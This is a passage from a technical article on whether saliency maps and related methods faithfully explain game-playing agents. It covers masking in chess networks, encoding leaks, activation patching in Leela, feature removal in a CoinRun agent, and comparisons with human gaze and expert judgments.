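1. The masker receives the whole board and outputs a probability P for each of 8 × 8 × 12 = 768 input values, one for every type and colour of piece on every square.
2. For each value, the program draws a random number X between 0 and 1. If P is greater than X, the value stays. Otherwise the program sets it to zero.
3. The chess network receives the masked board and predicts a probability for every move.
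4. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the prediction error plus a penalty, λ × ΣP, where λ is a small weight.

A piece with P = 0.9 is therefore visible to the chess network in nine out of ten draws. The map shows these probabilities. The network always receives information that doesn't describe pieces, such as whose turn it is.

Networks learn from slopes, but a tiny change in P normally leaves the randomly drawn mask unchanged, so the slope is zero and the masker would learn nothing from the prediction error. Hammersborg and Strümke use a standard workaround called the straight-through estimator. The program uses the hard 0 or 1 to compute the move, but computes the correction as if the mask value were P itself, with a slope of 1.

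For example, suppose λ is 0.01. If showing a knight reduces the prediction error at a rate of 0.05, the combined slope is −0.05 + 0.01 = −0.04, and training raises the knight's P. If the rate is 0.002, the slope is −0.002 + 0.01 = +0.008, and training lowers P. Pieces stay visible if showing them reduces the error at a rate above λ, so a different λ gives a different map. A stronger penalty usually also makes the chess network less accurate.

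The prediction error gives no gradient for P on empty squares, because their input values are zero whether the masker keeps them or not. Only the penalty acts on P there. The map still shows a value for each empty square, which is the highest P among the twelve kinds of piece. Any brightness on an empty square must carry over from positions where a piece stood on it, and doesn't measure whether the network needs the square to be empty.

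Training a strong chess network from scratch takes enormous computing power, so Hammersborg and Strümke trained a new network to imitate an existing Leela-type one. They recorded the existing network's move probabilities for positions from 2,051,512 high-level games and trained the new network and its masker to reproduce them in a single pass. A recorded game shows only one move per position, so learning from the moves people played would have taken about 12 million games, according to an estimate they cite. In their earlier preprint, they report that many combinations of network and masker were very unstable in training and that they fixed this with a smaller masker and slower learning.

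### The king and the bishop

For most of the chess puzzles they show, the maps captured the essence of the solution. Two exceptions are more informative.

In the first, White can checkmate in one move, yet the black king receives rather low importance. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest that the chess network can infer the king's position from the other pieces, because the king and a rook stand in an arrangement that is very common in high-level games. The masker would then hide the king to avoid the penalty for showing it. To check this, they moved the king to a less usual square, and its importance rose significantly.

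That is a fair test, because the king could have stayed dark. But it uses only one pair of positions, and moving the king changes the chess problem as well as how unusual the position is. A larger test could use many positions in which the same mate works against kings on common and uncommon squares. If the explanation is right, a low value means the king's position is easy to guess, and the network may still depend on it heavily.

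In the second puzzle, the bishop that has to make the winning move receives very low importance. Nothing else on the board seems to reveal that the bishop is there, so Hammersborg and Strümke conclude that the network and masker apparently didn't find the solution. Comparing the move probabilities of the copy and the original would show whether the original makes the same mistake. If the original plays the bishop move and the copy doesn't, the map describes a flaw introduced by the copying.

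Each map also covers all candidate moves at once, so a piece that matters for the best move can be hard to pick out among pieces that matter only for other moves. VisionMask produces a separate map for each action.

### What the guarantee covers

The chess network receives the same zeros for a hidden piece as for an empty square, so changing that piece can't affect the predicted move while the mask stays fixed. This holds only if the piece doesn't appear elsewhere in the input, such as in earlier positions. Where possible, Hammersborg and Strümke used networks that don't take earlier positions as input.

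The guarantee applies to the new network, not to the original, which always received every piece. A copy can make the same moves using different information. If someone copied the Pong agent this way, the penalty would favour showing only the ball or only the opponent's paddle, since the two are largely redundant. The map could then leave the opponent's paddle dark and be correct about the copy, even though the original needs the paddle.

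Even for the copy, the guarantee holds only while the mask stays fixed, but in use the mask changes with the board. The masker receives the whole board, including the pieces it hides, so a hidden piece can affect which other pieces stay visible.

For example, suppose that, with a certain set of visible pieces, the black king is on g8 in 90% of positions, and a rook move is best only if the king is there. The masker hides the king when it is on g8 and shows it everywhere else. The chess network then learns that a hidden king is always on g8, so it can play the rook move with certainty. The visible pieces alone would justify only 90% confidence, and the other 10% comes from the masker's choice to hide the king. This arrangement would produce the pattern in the puzzle, where the king is dark on its usual square and bright on an unusual one.

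Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a formal definition of this kind of leak. An explanation is encoding if

P(answer | visible values, and the fact that the method selected them) ≠ P(answer | visible values)

for some set of explanations that has a positive probability of occurring. In the king example, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.9.

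Hammersborg and Strümke acknowledge that their penalty may obscure information more than it removes it, and that it seems to make the chess network learn somewhat adversarial representations. They reply that any network probably learns counter-intuitive representations, and that their method at least makes them visible. That defence is reasonable if the goal is to study the new network, but it doesn't help someone who wants to understand the original, which was under no training pressure to develop such representations.

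### Predictions hidden in the choice of pixels

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines methods that train a selector and a predictor together. In an extreme test, one of these methods, L2X, was limited to selecting a single pixel out of 784 to explain each picture of a handwritten digit. Its predictor still identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, close to the 97.8% of a network that received the whole picture. The pixel's value alone doesn't contain enough information to identify the digit, but the selector had already recognised the digit and encoded it in the pixel's location.

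Jethani and colleagues prove that penalizing the number of selected features encourages this. If the input fully determines the answer, and there are at least as many features as possible answers, the best solution under such a penalty selects at most one feature. A penalty meant to produce a short, honest explanation can therefore lead the mask to encode the answer in its choice of feature.

A chess masker has somewhat less freedom, because a hidden piece looks like an empty square and only pieces on the board can carry a code. But with 20 pieces on the board, there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 ways to leave exactly two visible, which is more than enough to give each of the 30 or 40 legal moves in a typical position its own code. The random draws don't prevent such a code, since training can push each P close to 0 or 1. Most of Hammersborg and Strümke's maps mark pieces relevant to the puzzle,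 which is evidence against such an arbitrary code, but weaker evidence against a partial leak like the one in the king example.

Jethani and colleagues also prove that jointly trained methods tend to leave out features that only determine which other features matter. For example, a Seaquest policy might head for the surface if oxygen is low and otherwise attack the nearest shark. A masker could show only the water's surface in the first case and only the shark in the second. A predictor trained with it could then choose the right action from which object is visible, and the map would never show the oxygen bar, even though the policy uses it to choose between the two actions. VisionMask is less exposed to this problem because its agent is frozen and has never learned to infer the action from which object the masker leaves visible. If the filler would mislead the agent about its oxygen, the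 masker has to show the bar.

Requiring the remainder to be uninformative doesn't rule out this kind of omission. Puli and colleagues show this with three fair coins, a, b and c. The answer matches a 90% of the time if c is heads, and b 90% of the time if c is tails. An explanation that shows a when c is heads and b when c is tails never shows c. Predictions from it are right 90% of the time, but someone who sees the value of a without knowing why it was selected can be right only 70% of the time. The two hidden coins contain no information about the answer, so ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, gives this explanation a perfect score. VisionMask's entropy loss imposes a similar requirement, and on its own it wouldn't rule out this kind of mask either.

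### Predicting the move from the mask alone

A direct way to check for leaks is to train a separate network to predict the agent's action from the mask alone. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on small photographs in ten categories. They took masks from ordinary gradient-based saliency maps, discarded all the pixel values, and trained a classifier on the black-and-white patterns. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier that received the full pictures.

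Nobody had trained those maps to encode the answer. They probably reveal it partly because a mask around a ship is shaped like a ship. A high score in this control therefore shows that the mask contains the answer, but not that a masker has learned to encode it. It also means that good predictions from a masked picture are weak evidence that the visible pixels matter. Rong and colleagues recommend filling removed pixels with a noisy average of their neighbours, which makes the mask much harder to detect. With a fixed filler, a small network could identify the removed pixels almost perfectly.

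For the chess masker, the control could work like this:

1. Freeze the trained masker and run it on many new positions.
2. For each position, record only which squares hold a visible piece, without the type or colour.
3. Train a fresh network to predict the chess network's preferred move from these squares.
4. Repeat this with the same number of pieces chosen at random from each position.

The last step matters because the location of any piece gives some information about the position. If the fresh network predicts 40% of moves from the masker's choices and 10% from random ones, the choice of pieces carries a lot of information about the move. These figures are invented, and Hammersborg and Strümke did not run this control.

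Even a large gap wouldn't show that the chess network uses the information. Jethani and colleagues developed EVAL-X to test that. It trains a new predictor on inputs with random masks, which keep each feature with a probability of one half. Because these masks don't depend on the input, they can't reveal the answer, and the predictor can learn only from the visible values. It then receives the explanations to be tested. The table gives the accuracy on handwritten digits, where guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

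| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's single pixel was almost useless without the shared code. Jethani and colleagues' own method, REAL-X, trains its predictor on random masks from the start and trains the selector to suit that predictor. In tests where one feature decided which others mattered, REAL-X selected that feature every time, while L2X and INVASE selected it in 24% to 62% of cases.

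In the coin example, EVAL-X scores the explanation that switches between a and b higher than one that always shows c, even though only the first is encoding. To correct this, Puli and colleagues propose another score, STRIPE-X, which builds on a measure of how much information the fact that inputs were selected adds to their visible values. They prove that STRIPE-X ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one.

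Chess also allows a simpler test, because researchers can edit the board. They could move a hidden piece to a square that changes the best move, then run the masker again. With the old mask, the chess network's answer can't change. If the new mask still hides the piece but the network finds the new best move, information about the piece must have reached it through the choice of visible pieces. The king puzzle would be a good first case, and researchers could move the king between several common squares.

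An agent's designers could also borrow the idea behind REAL-X by training a copy of the policy on randomly masked inputs, freezing it, and only then training the masker. The copy would be able to handle masked inputs, but it could not have learned to infer the action from the masker's choice of what to hide. Because it is still a copy, any claim about the original agent needs to be tested on the original.

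## Testing dependence inside the network

Researchers can test an agent by changing numbers inside the network instead of masking its screen. Each layer turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers, called activations. Changing some of these leaves the screen or board intact, so researchers don't have to choose a filler for masked areas. They can also test whether the agent depends on information that has no single location in the picture. For example, a network that relies on the distance between the two paddles in Pong has to compute that distance after receiving the screen and before choosing a move.

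### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. For a chess network that gives each move a probability, it works as follows:

1. Run the network on the original position and record the probability of the best move.
2. Make a corrupted position that differs in one detail, such as an extra pawn, and in which that move is no longer good. Run the network on it and store the activations.
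3. Run the original position again, but overwrite the activations at one point, such as one square in the tenth layer, with the stored ones. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Measure how far the probability of the best move has fallen.

Researchers usually report the fall in log odds, ln[p / (1 − p)]. If a move starts with a probability of 50%, a fall of 0.55 lowers it to 37% and a fall of 1.88 lowers it to 13%.

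A large fall suggests that the overwritten activations contained information about the original position that later layers use. The test covers only information that differs between the two positions, so if the king stands on the same square in both, patching can't remove its location.

Researchers can also copy an activation in the other direction, from the original run into the corrupted one. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that if this restores the original output, the activation was sufficient to produce it in that context. The two directions can give different results when information is redundant, as deletion and insertion do. If either of two squares can supply the information, corrupting one doesn't change the move, but restoring one after both are corrupted brings the move back.

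### Future moves in Leela's network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues patched Leela's policy network, which they ran without search. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, so they could patch one square at a time. Before patching, they retrained the network slightly to work without earlier positions. The retrained network played as well as the original, but strictly speaking, their results describe the retrained version.

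They wanted positions that are hard to solve by rules of thumb, so they started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and discarded those that a much weaker version of Leela could solve. The weaker network has 390,000 parameters, while the full network has 109 million. They then kept only the puzzles where the full network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50%, which left about 22,500.

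They also used the weaker network to choose the corruptions. Of the candidate edits to each position, they kept those that cut the strong network's probability for the best move to below 10% but lowered the weaker network's log odds for it by no more than 0.2. They dropped edits that made the position much better for the player, because these often created an even better move, such as capturing a queen. From the rest, they took the edit that changed the weaker network's move probabilities least. The chosen edit therefore spoils the move for the strong network but hardly affects the weaker one, so the reason the move fails is more likely to involve look-ahead.

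In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. The edit was on h6. Patching h6 had the largest effect in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones. Across all puzzles, patching the destination square of the player's second move lowered the log odds of the first move by an average of 1.88 in layer 10. The largest effect among 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. Picking the largest of 61 favours the other squares, so the difference is convincing.

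The researchers also looked for the route this information takes. An attention head is a part of a layer that passes information between squares, with a weight for each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 ordered pairs of squares. In one head in layer 12, they zeroed only the weight that carries information from the second move's target square to the first move's. This lowered the log odds by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, and had a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 weights together. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, so the information probably takes other routes too.

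Finally, they trained a probe, a small separate model that predicts a particular fact from a network's activations. Given the first move's target square, the probe predicted with 92% accuracy where the player's best move two turns ahead would land. A probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights reached 15%. The 92% applies to puzzles that Leela solves and in which the opponent's reply is easy to predict, so accuracy would probably be lower in ordinary positions.

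A map that scores only the pieces now on the board can't show this kind of dependence. When the network chooses the knight move, the rook is still on d4, and if h4 is empty, the map leaves it dark. The map might highlight the rook if removing it changes the network's output, but it wouldn't show whether the rook matters for what it does on d4 or for the later checkmate on h4.

A board coloured with the patching results also shouldn't be read as an ordinary saliency map. By layer 10, the activations for h4 contain information from other squares, so a large effect there doesn't mean that the network depends on what stands on h4 now.

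### Later tests on Leela

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to longer puzzles. In most types of five-move puzzle, patching the square of the player's third move also had an effect. A probe could still decode the player's fourth move, but with low accuracy.

The layer-12 head mattered much more in puzzles where the opponent immediately captured the piece that had just moved than in other puzzles. In 83% of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before filtering. Their averages therefore mostly describe sacrifices and exchanges.

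Cruz also tested 609 puzzles in which Leela rated two first moves about equally. Corrupting the square of the follow-up move in one line often made the network favour the other line. This is good evidence that the choice depends on how both lines continue, although Cruz leaves open whether the network is planning or matching elaborate patterns.

Look-ahead can be active in the network without deciding the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations after each layer through Leela's output stage to see which move ranked highest at that point. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move ranked highest at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Patching gave similar results on these puzzles, and a probe could read the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles that Leela solved.

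In one of these puzzles, zeroing the single weight in the layer-12 head lowered the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. This is a fall of about 1.8 in log odds, nearly as much as a fall from 50% to 13%, but the network would not have played the winning move in either case. Researchers who want to know what a policy's choice of move depends on should therefore report how often the preferred move changes, as well as the change in log odds.

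Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play overrides the winning moves, many of which are sacrifices. They shifted the activations in layer 13 so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. Shifts in random directions helped much less. But in a general set of puzzles, the same shift led the network to solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, so the shift did more than stop winning moves from being overridden. It may work partly by favouring aggressive moves, which tend to be the solutions to puzzles.

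Networks other than Leela have also learned to look ahead. Sandmann and colleagues cite work that identified planning inside networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game.

### Blinding a CoinRun agent

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) permanently edited an agent's network and then had the agent continue playing. The agent played CoinRun on randomly generated levels, where it had to avoid enemies and stationary buzzsaws on its way to the coin.

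They first used Integrated Gradients, with all-zero activations as the starting point, to divide the agent's value estimate among the activations of a hidden layer. They then grouped the layer's channels, each of which responds to a certain pattern anywhere on the screen, into a few features. They labelled each feature by looking at the patches of screen that activated it most, and found one for buzzsaws, one for coins and one for enemies moving left.

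This kind of map shows both where an area is and what the network processes it as. At one moment, the agent's value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background had activated the coin feature. An ordinary saliency map might have marked the shape, but it wouldn't have shown that the network was processing it as a coin.

The labels are still human interpretations, and the attribution explains the value estimate, not the actions. To test whether the agent's play depended on a feature, Hilton and colleagues removed it. If h is the list of channel activations at one place and v is the feature's direction, the edited network uses

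h′ = h − (h · v / |v|²) v

For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), then h′ = (0, 4). The researchers built this calculation into the next layer's weights, so it applied throughout the game. They tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
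| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent fail at buzzsaws about 34 times as often, while its other failures hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the agent uses the feature to avoid buzzsaws, because general damage to the network would have caused other failures too.

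The enemy edit was less precise. The number of levels the agent failed because of enemies moving right rose from about 12 to 97, which is hard to reconcile with Hilton and colleagues' statement that the edits had no measurable effect on the agent's other abilities. They point out, however, that enemies can change direction, so some of these enemies may have been moving left when the agent needed to react.

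Making the buzzsaws invisible shows how incomplete the blindness was. The edit produced only

(12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37) ≈ 39%

of the increase in buzzsaw failures that invisibility caused. By repeating the edit, the researchers reached about 50%, but they couldn't get further without harming other abilities. They conclude that the agent has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Without the test on the changed game, a 34-fold increase could easily have passed for near-total blindness.

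### Information that is present and information that is used

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. Cruz found that a probe could read the opponent's future moves from Leela's activations, although patching the squares of those moves had little direct effect. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports a similar result for language models trained on a board game. Whose turn it was could be read from the activations throughout, but shifting the activations along the direction that separates X's turn from O's did not by itself determine the move.

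In other cases the network does use the information. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses Othello-GPT, a network trained on sequences of Othello moves. When researchers edited its activations so that a probe decoded a different board position, the network's predicted moves shifted towards those legal in that position.

Pálsson and Björnsson, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), tested whether a probe's accuracy indicates how important a concept is. They trained probes on the neural network that Stockfish uses to evaluate positions, to detect whether a position contained each of six concepts. For each concept, they then trained a new network on data that excluded positions containing it. The new network played 9,000 games against the regular one, and the researchers measured its loss of strength in Elo, the standard chess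 rating scale.

| Concept removed from training | Loss in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

Probe accuracy and this measure of importance were only moderately correlated, at 0.68 to 0.73 depending on the type of probe. The bishop pair and the knight pair had nearly the same probe accuracy, although losing the bishop-pair concept led to a drop of about twice as many points. The correlation rose to 0.83–0.92 when the researchers instead used the difference in probe accuracy between the regular network and the one trained without the concept.

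With only six concepts, a correlation has to be above about 0.81 to differ from zero at the usual 5% significance level, so the data can't establish that the second approach is better. The contrast between bishops and knights is firmer evidence. The Elo loss measures how much a new network gains from training on such positions, which may differ from how much the original network uses the concept when it evaluates a particular position.

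A failed probe is also ambiguous, because the network may lack the information or may hold it in a form the probe can't read well. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then rebuild it. The network learned to do this almost perfectly, so the 32 numbers contained the information. But as the network improved, the accuracy of a linear probe on those numbers levelled off and then fell. A small neural network used as a probe followed the improvement more closely.

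### Why patching results can mislead

A patched network combines one square's activations from the corrupted position with the other 63 from the original. This mixture might not arise from any real position, so the network can fail because the internal state is unfamiliar, just as an agent can fail on a masked screen. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends patching unrelated activations as a control.

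Jenner and colleagues used a control of this kind in another test on Leela. Some of its attention heads mostly connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. The researchers blocked information leaving the target square of the player's second move, but only in the heads that matched the piece making that move. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking a random square, or the heads for other types of piece, had little effect, so disturbing the network can't by itself explain the drop.

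*The Weight of Silence* (2026) notes that the choice of corrupted position, replacement and measure can change the conclusion, even for the same network and data.

When a patch has little effect, later layers may have restored what it removed. Pálsson and Björnsson describe an experiment by Elazar and colleagues, who erased a concept from a network's activations and found that later layers could recover part of it. The method erased only what a linear probe can read. In the Leela puzzle, patching h4 in an early layer would leave the activations for the rook on d4 untouched, and later layers might recompute the same checkmate. Patching h4 in several successive layers would make this harder.

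Patching one place at a time can also miss interactions between places. Suppose that activation A feeds activation B, that B normally equals A, and that both are 0 in the original run. Two possible formulas for the output are:

- A + B
- A + B + A × (B − A)

If a researcher sets A to 1, B also becomes 1, and both formulas give 2. If only B becomes 1, both give 1. The formulas differ only when the researcher sets A to 1 and holds B at 0. The first then gives 1 and the second gives 0.

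In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) calculate how much this can hide. A cubic formula for two activations has 10 coefficients. If the connection between the activations is a straight line, patching them one at a time determines only 7 combinations of these coefficients, leaving 30% undetermined. For five activations, it determines 16 combinations of 56 coefficients, leaving 71% undetermined.

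They also tested three language models, and joint patching made the predicted interaction more than ten times as visible in 171 of 185 runs. But an interaction that patching could miss may be small. In a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, changing the earlier component altered the later one's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. For Leela, a researcher could patch the target squares of the player's first two moves separately, then patch the second square while holding the first at its original activations.

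## What agreement with human players does and does not show

Patching, masking and editing the game all test a saliency map against the agent. Other studies use people instead, checking whether the map marks the places where players look or the pieces that experts consider important, or whether it helps people do better at some task. These studies measure plausibility, but readers can easily mistake a good result for evidence of faithfulness.

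### How to measure agreement

An eye tracker records the points on the screen where a player looks. Researchers blur the points into a gaze map, scale it so that its values add up to 1, and do the same with the saliency map. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, compare the two maps in two ways. One is the ordinary correlation between them. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

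KL = Σ Q ln(Q / P)

where Q is the gaze map and P the saliency map. It is zero when the maps are identical.

Suppose a Pong player looks at the ball half the time and at their own paddle the other half.

| | Ball | Own paddle | Opponent's paddle | Displayed score | Correlation | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Map A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
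| Map B | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 1.29 |
| Map C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Map A marks an object the player didn't look at, and map B misses one the player did look at. Both maps have the same correlation with the player's gaze, but map B has a much worse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Guo and colleagues include KL because it penalizes a map more for missing what the player looked at than for marking something extra. People can keep track of things without looking at them, so a map shouldn't be penalized much for marking more than the gaze does.

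Map C agrees perfectly with the player on both measures. But if the agent is one of those whose performance collapses when the opponent's paddle is hidden, map C leaves out the object the agent needs, and map A is more accurate.

Another measure, normalized scanpath saliency (NSS), rescales the saliency map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages it over the points where the player looked. An NSS of 1 means those points are, on average, one standard deviation brighter than the map's mean. Players spend much of their time looking near the middle of the screen, so a map can get a high NSS just by being bright there. Shuffled AUC corrects for this by estimating how often the map is brighter at a point the player looked at in this frame than at a point a player looked at in another frame, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

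A map can score well above chance on agreement with predicted human gaze just by marking the middle of the screen. Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, trained masks to keep the parts of the screen that best predict a player's next action, with one set for people and one for trained agents. They measured how much predicted human gaze fell on the marked parts, where 1 is chance. Over six Atari games, the masks for people averaged 3.75, the masks for agents 3.25, and a blob in the middle of the screen 2.92. In Enduro, the blob scored 5.05 and the mask for people 3.36. The average differences between the masks for people and the masks for agents, and between the masks for people and the blob, were not statistically significant.

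In chess, experts can mark the important pieces directly. The usual score is again an AUC, here the probability that a marked piece gets a higher saliency score than an unmarked one. Suppose experts mark two of five pieces. The map gives the marked pieces 0.9 and 0.4, and the others 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The marked piece has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6 ≈ 0.83.

Researchers can also give people a task and compare their accuracy or speed with and without the map. If the task is solving chess puzzles, the comparison shows whether the map helps people play chess. To test whether the map helps people understand the agent, researchers could ask them to predict its next move, especially when it is about to make a mistake. The hint-pixel study came closer to this second kind of task by having students judge two agents, while VisionMask's participants only said whether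 the explanations seemed reasonable.

### Gaze and saliency in six Atari games

Guo and colleagues compared people and agents in Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man, Montezuma's Revenge and Seaquest. Their gaze data came from Atari-HEAD, a public set of recordings in which players advanced the game almost frame by frame, so they had time to look properly. Because agents get into situations that good players avoid, the researchers trained a network to predict where a person would look on any screen. Its predictions correlated at 0.56 with real gaze in recordings it hadn't trained on. They used the blur map for the agents, which were trained with PPO, and averaged it over five agents on 100 screens per game.

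The correlation between the agents' maps and predicted gaze was 0.17 before training and 0.32 after. Even the higher figure accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between pixels (0.32² ≈ 0.10). During training, the maps became more similar to human gaze as the agents' scores rose, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.81 in the five games where the agents scored any points.

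Two things that both increase during training will correlate even if neither affects the other, so the correlation between human-like attention and score is weak evidence that such attention makes an agent play well. The result is still informative, because the correlation with the score was only 0.40 when the researchers replaced human gaze with a map of movement on the screen, and −0.26 when they used a map of eye-catching colours and edges.

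They also compared agents trained with other algorithms. Agents with more human-like maps tended to score higher, with an average correlation of 0.63 over five games, although the correlation in Frostbite was weak and not statistically significant. They cropped out the displayed score here because the maps of agents that learn Q-values tend to highlight it. Cropping makes the algorithms easier to compare, but it also removes one of the areas where agents and people differ most.

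Some differences between human gaze and an agent's saliency map arise because people have memory. Guo and colleagues varied the discount factor γ, which sets how much weight an agent gives to later rewards, and found that maps were most like human gaze at γ = 0.9. At 0.9999, the Breakout map shifted from the ball to the number of lives left. In Seaquest, the maps of agents with a high γ highlighted the oxygen bar, while the model of human gaze highlighted an approaching enemy. A person also needs to know how much oxygen is left, but can remember it and glance at the bar now and then. Such a mismatch doesn't show that the agent or its map is wrong.

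To find out why agents fail, the researchers took 100 screens per game from just before the agent lost a life. They left out Freeway, which the agent played almost perfectly. If the saliency map was less like human gaze than on ordinary screens, they attributed the failure to the agent's attention. If it was more like human gaze, they concluded that the agent attended to the right things but chose the wrong action.

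By this reasoning, the agent failed in Montezuma's Revenge and Frostbite because it attended to the wrong things, and in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest because it chose the wrong actions. In one Frostbite scene, the map marked an igloo entrance while an enemy approached the player from the left. In one Ms. Pac-Man scene, the map marked both the player and the ghost about to catch her, but the agent still ran into the ghost.

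This diagnosis assumes that the agent needs to attend to whatever a person would look at. The screens also differ in more than the outcome. When a ghost is right next to the player, gaze and saliency both have one obvious place to fall, so similarity could rise whatever the agent's policy. Editing the game to remove the enemy from the Frostbite scene would test the diagnosis better. If the agent still acts the same way, it was ignoring the enemy. Guo and colleagues themselves recommend this kind of follow-up, and present human gaze as a way to find scenes worth testing.

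### A closer match without better play

Human-like maps are less closely linked to good play when the networks differ in design. Nikulin and colleagues used the Atari-HEAD recordings to compare five networks with built-in attention: three versions of their own and two based on earlier designs. Their version with coarse patches had the highest average score of the five in every game, but its maps matched human gaze most closely in only one.

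| Game | Coarse version: NSS | Coarse version: score | Best-matching network: NSS | Best-matching network: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.51 | 624 | 1.39 | 532 |
| Enduro | 1.59 | 5,094 | (same network) | (same network) |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.63 | 5,421 | 0.94 | 3,943 |
| Seaquest | 0.56 | 2,440 | 0.96 | 1,670 |
| Space Invaders | 1.66 | 9,359 | 1.90 | 2,096 |

The scores vary a lot, most of all in Space Invaders, where the coarse version's standard deviation was larger than its average. Its good match in Enduro also mostly disappears under shuffled AUC, where it scores 0.53, barely above chance. The map seems to be bright where players generally look rather than where they look in a particular frame. This is consistent with how well Krauss and Yairi's blob did in the same game.

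Nikulin and colleagues conclude that no network is clearly best and that all of them match gaze better than random. The second claim is too strong, because the small-patch version had a negative NSS, meaning a worse match than random, in Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders. Part of the variation may come from how they drew the maps. Coarse patches spread brightness over a large area, which changes how well a map matches gaze even though the agent plays the same way.

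### Chess experts and chess players

*Explain Your Move* tested SARFA on 100 chess puzzles with one correct move each. Three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces important for playing that move, and a piece counted as important if at least two of them marked it. SARFA's AUC was 0.92, higher than those of the blur-map formulas and the object-map formula on the same positions.

The moves being explained were mainly Stockfish's, and nobody asked the experts what Stockfish relied on. The page for the *Chess Saliency Dataset* describes the experts' marks as showing "what experts actually pay attention to" and then calls SARFA the most accurate method, but this accuracy is in predicting those marks.

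A check in the same paper has a similar limit. The researchers removed a random piece that the experts had left unmarked and redrew the maps, and the AUC was still 0.92. They got the same result when they removed pieces that SARFA had rated unimportant. This shows that the maps still agree with the experts after a small change to the board. To test faithfulness, the researchers needed to check whether Stockfish still played the same move.

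They also gave 15 puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000. Each puzzle came with no map or with a map from one of three methods.

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.8% | 71.0 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.6% | 102.3 seconds |

The paper's text describes the maps from Iyer and colleagues' method as slightly better than no map, but according to the table they were far worse than no map. Either way, SARFA's maps helped. If the researchers divided the puzzles evenly, each row of the table represents about 150 answers, so a gain of nearly 16 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

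The maps explained the winning move, so a good map worked as a hint. A strong player could have made an equally helpful map by circling the key pieces, without consulting Stockfish. The low scores of the other two methods don't show that their maps were false either. A map that marks White's queen in the bishop-to-b6 position is correct about Stockfish's evaluation but doesn't help anyone find the move.

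### What people know before they start playing

People bring a lot of knowledge to a new game, but an agent trained from scratch has none of it. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. They then made versions that looked different but had the same rules. A different group of 120 people played each version, without being told the goal.

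| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Objects drawn as something misleading | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
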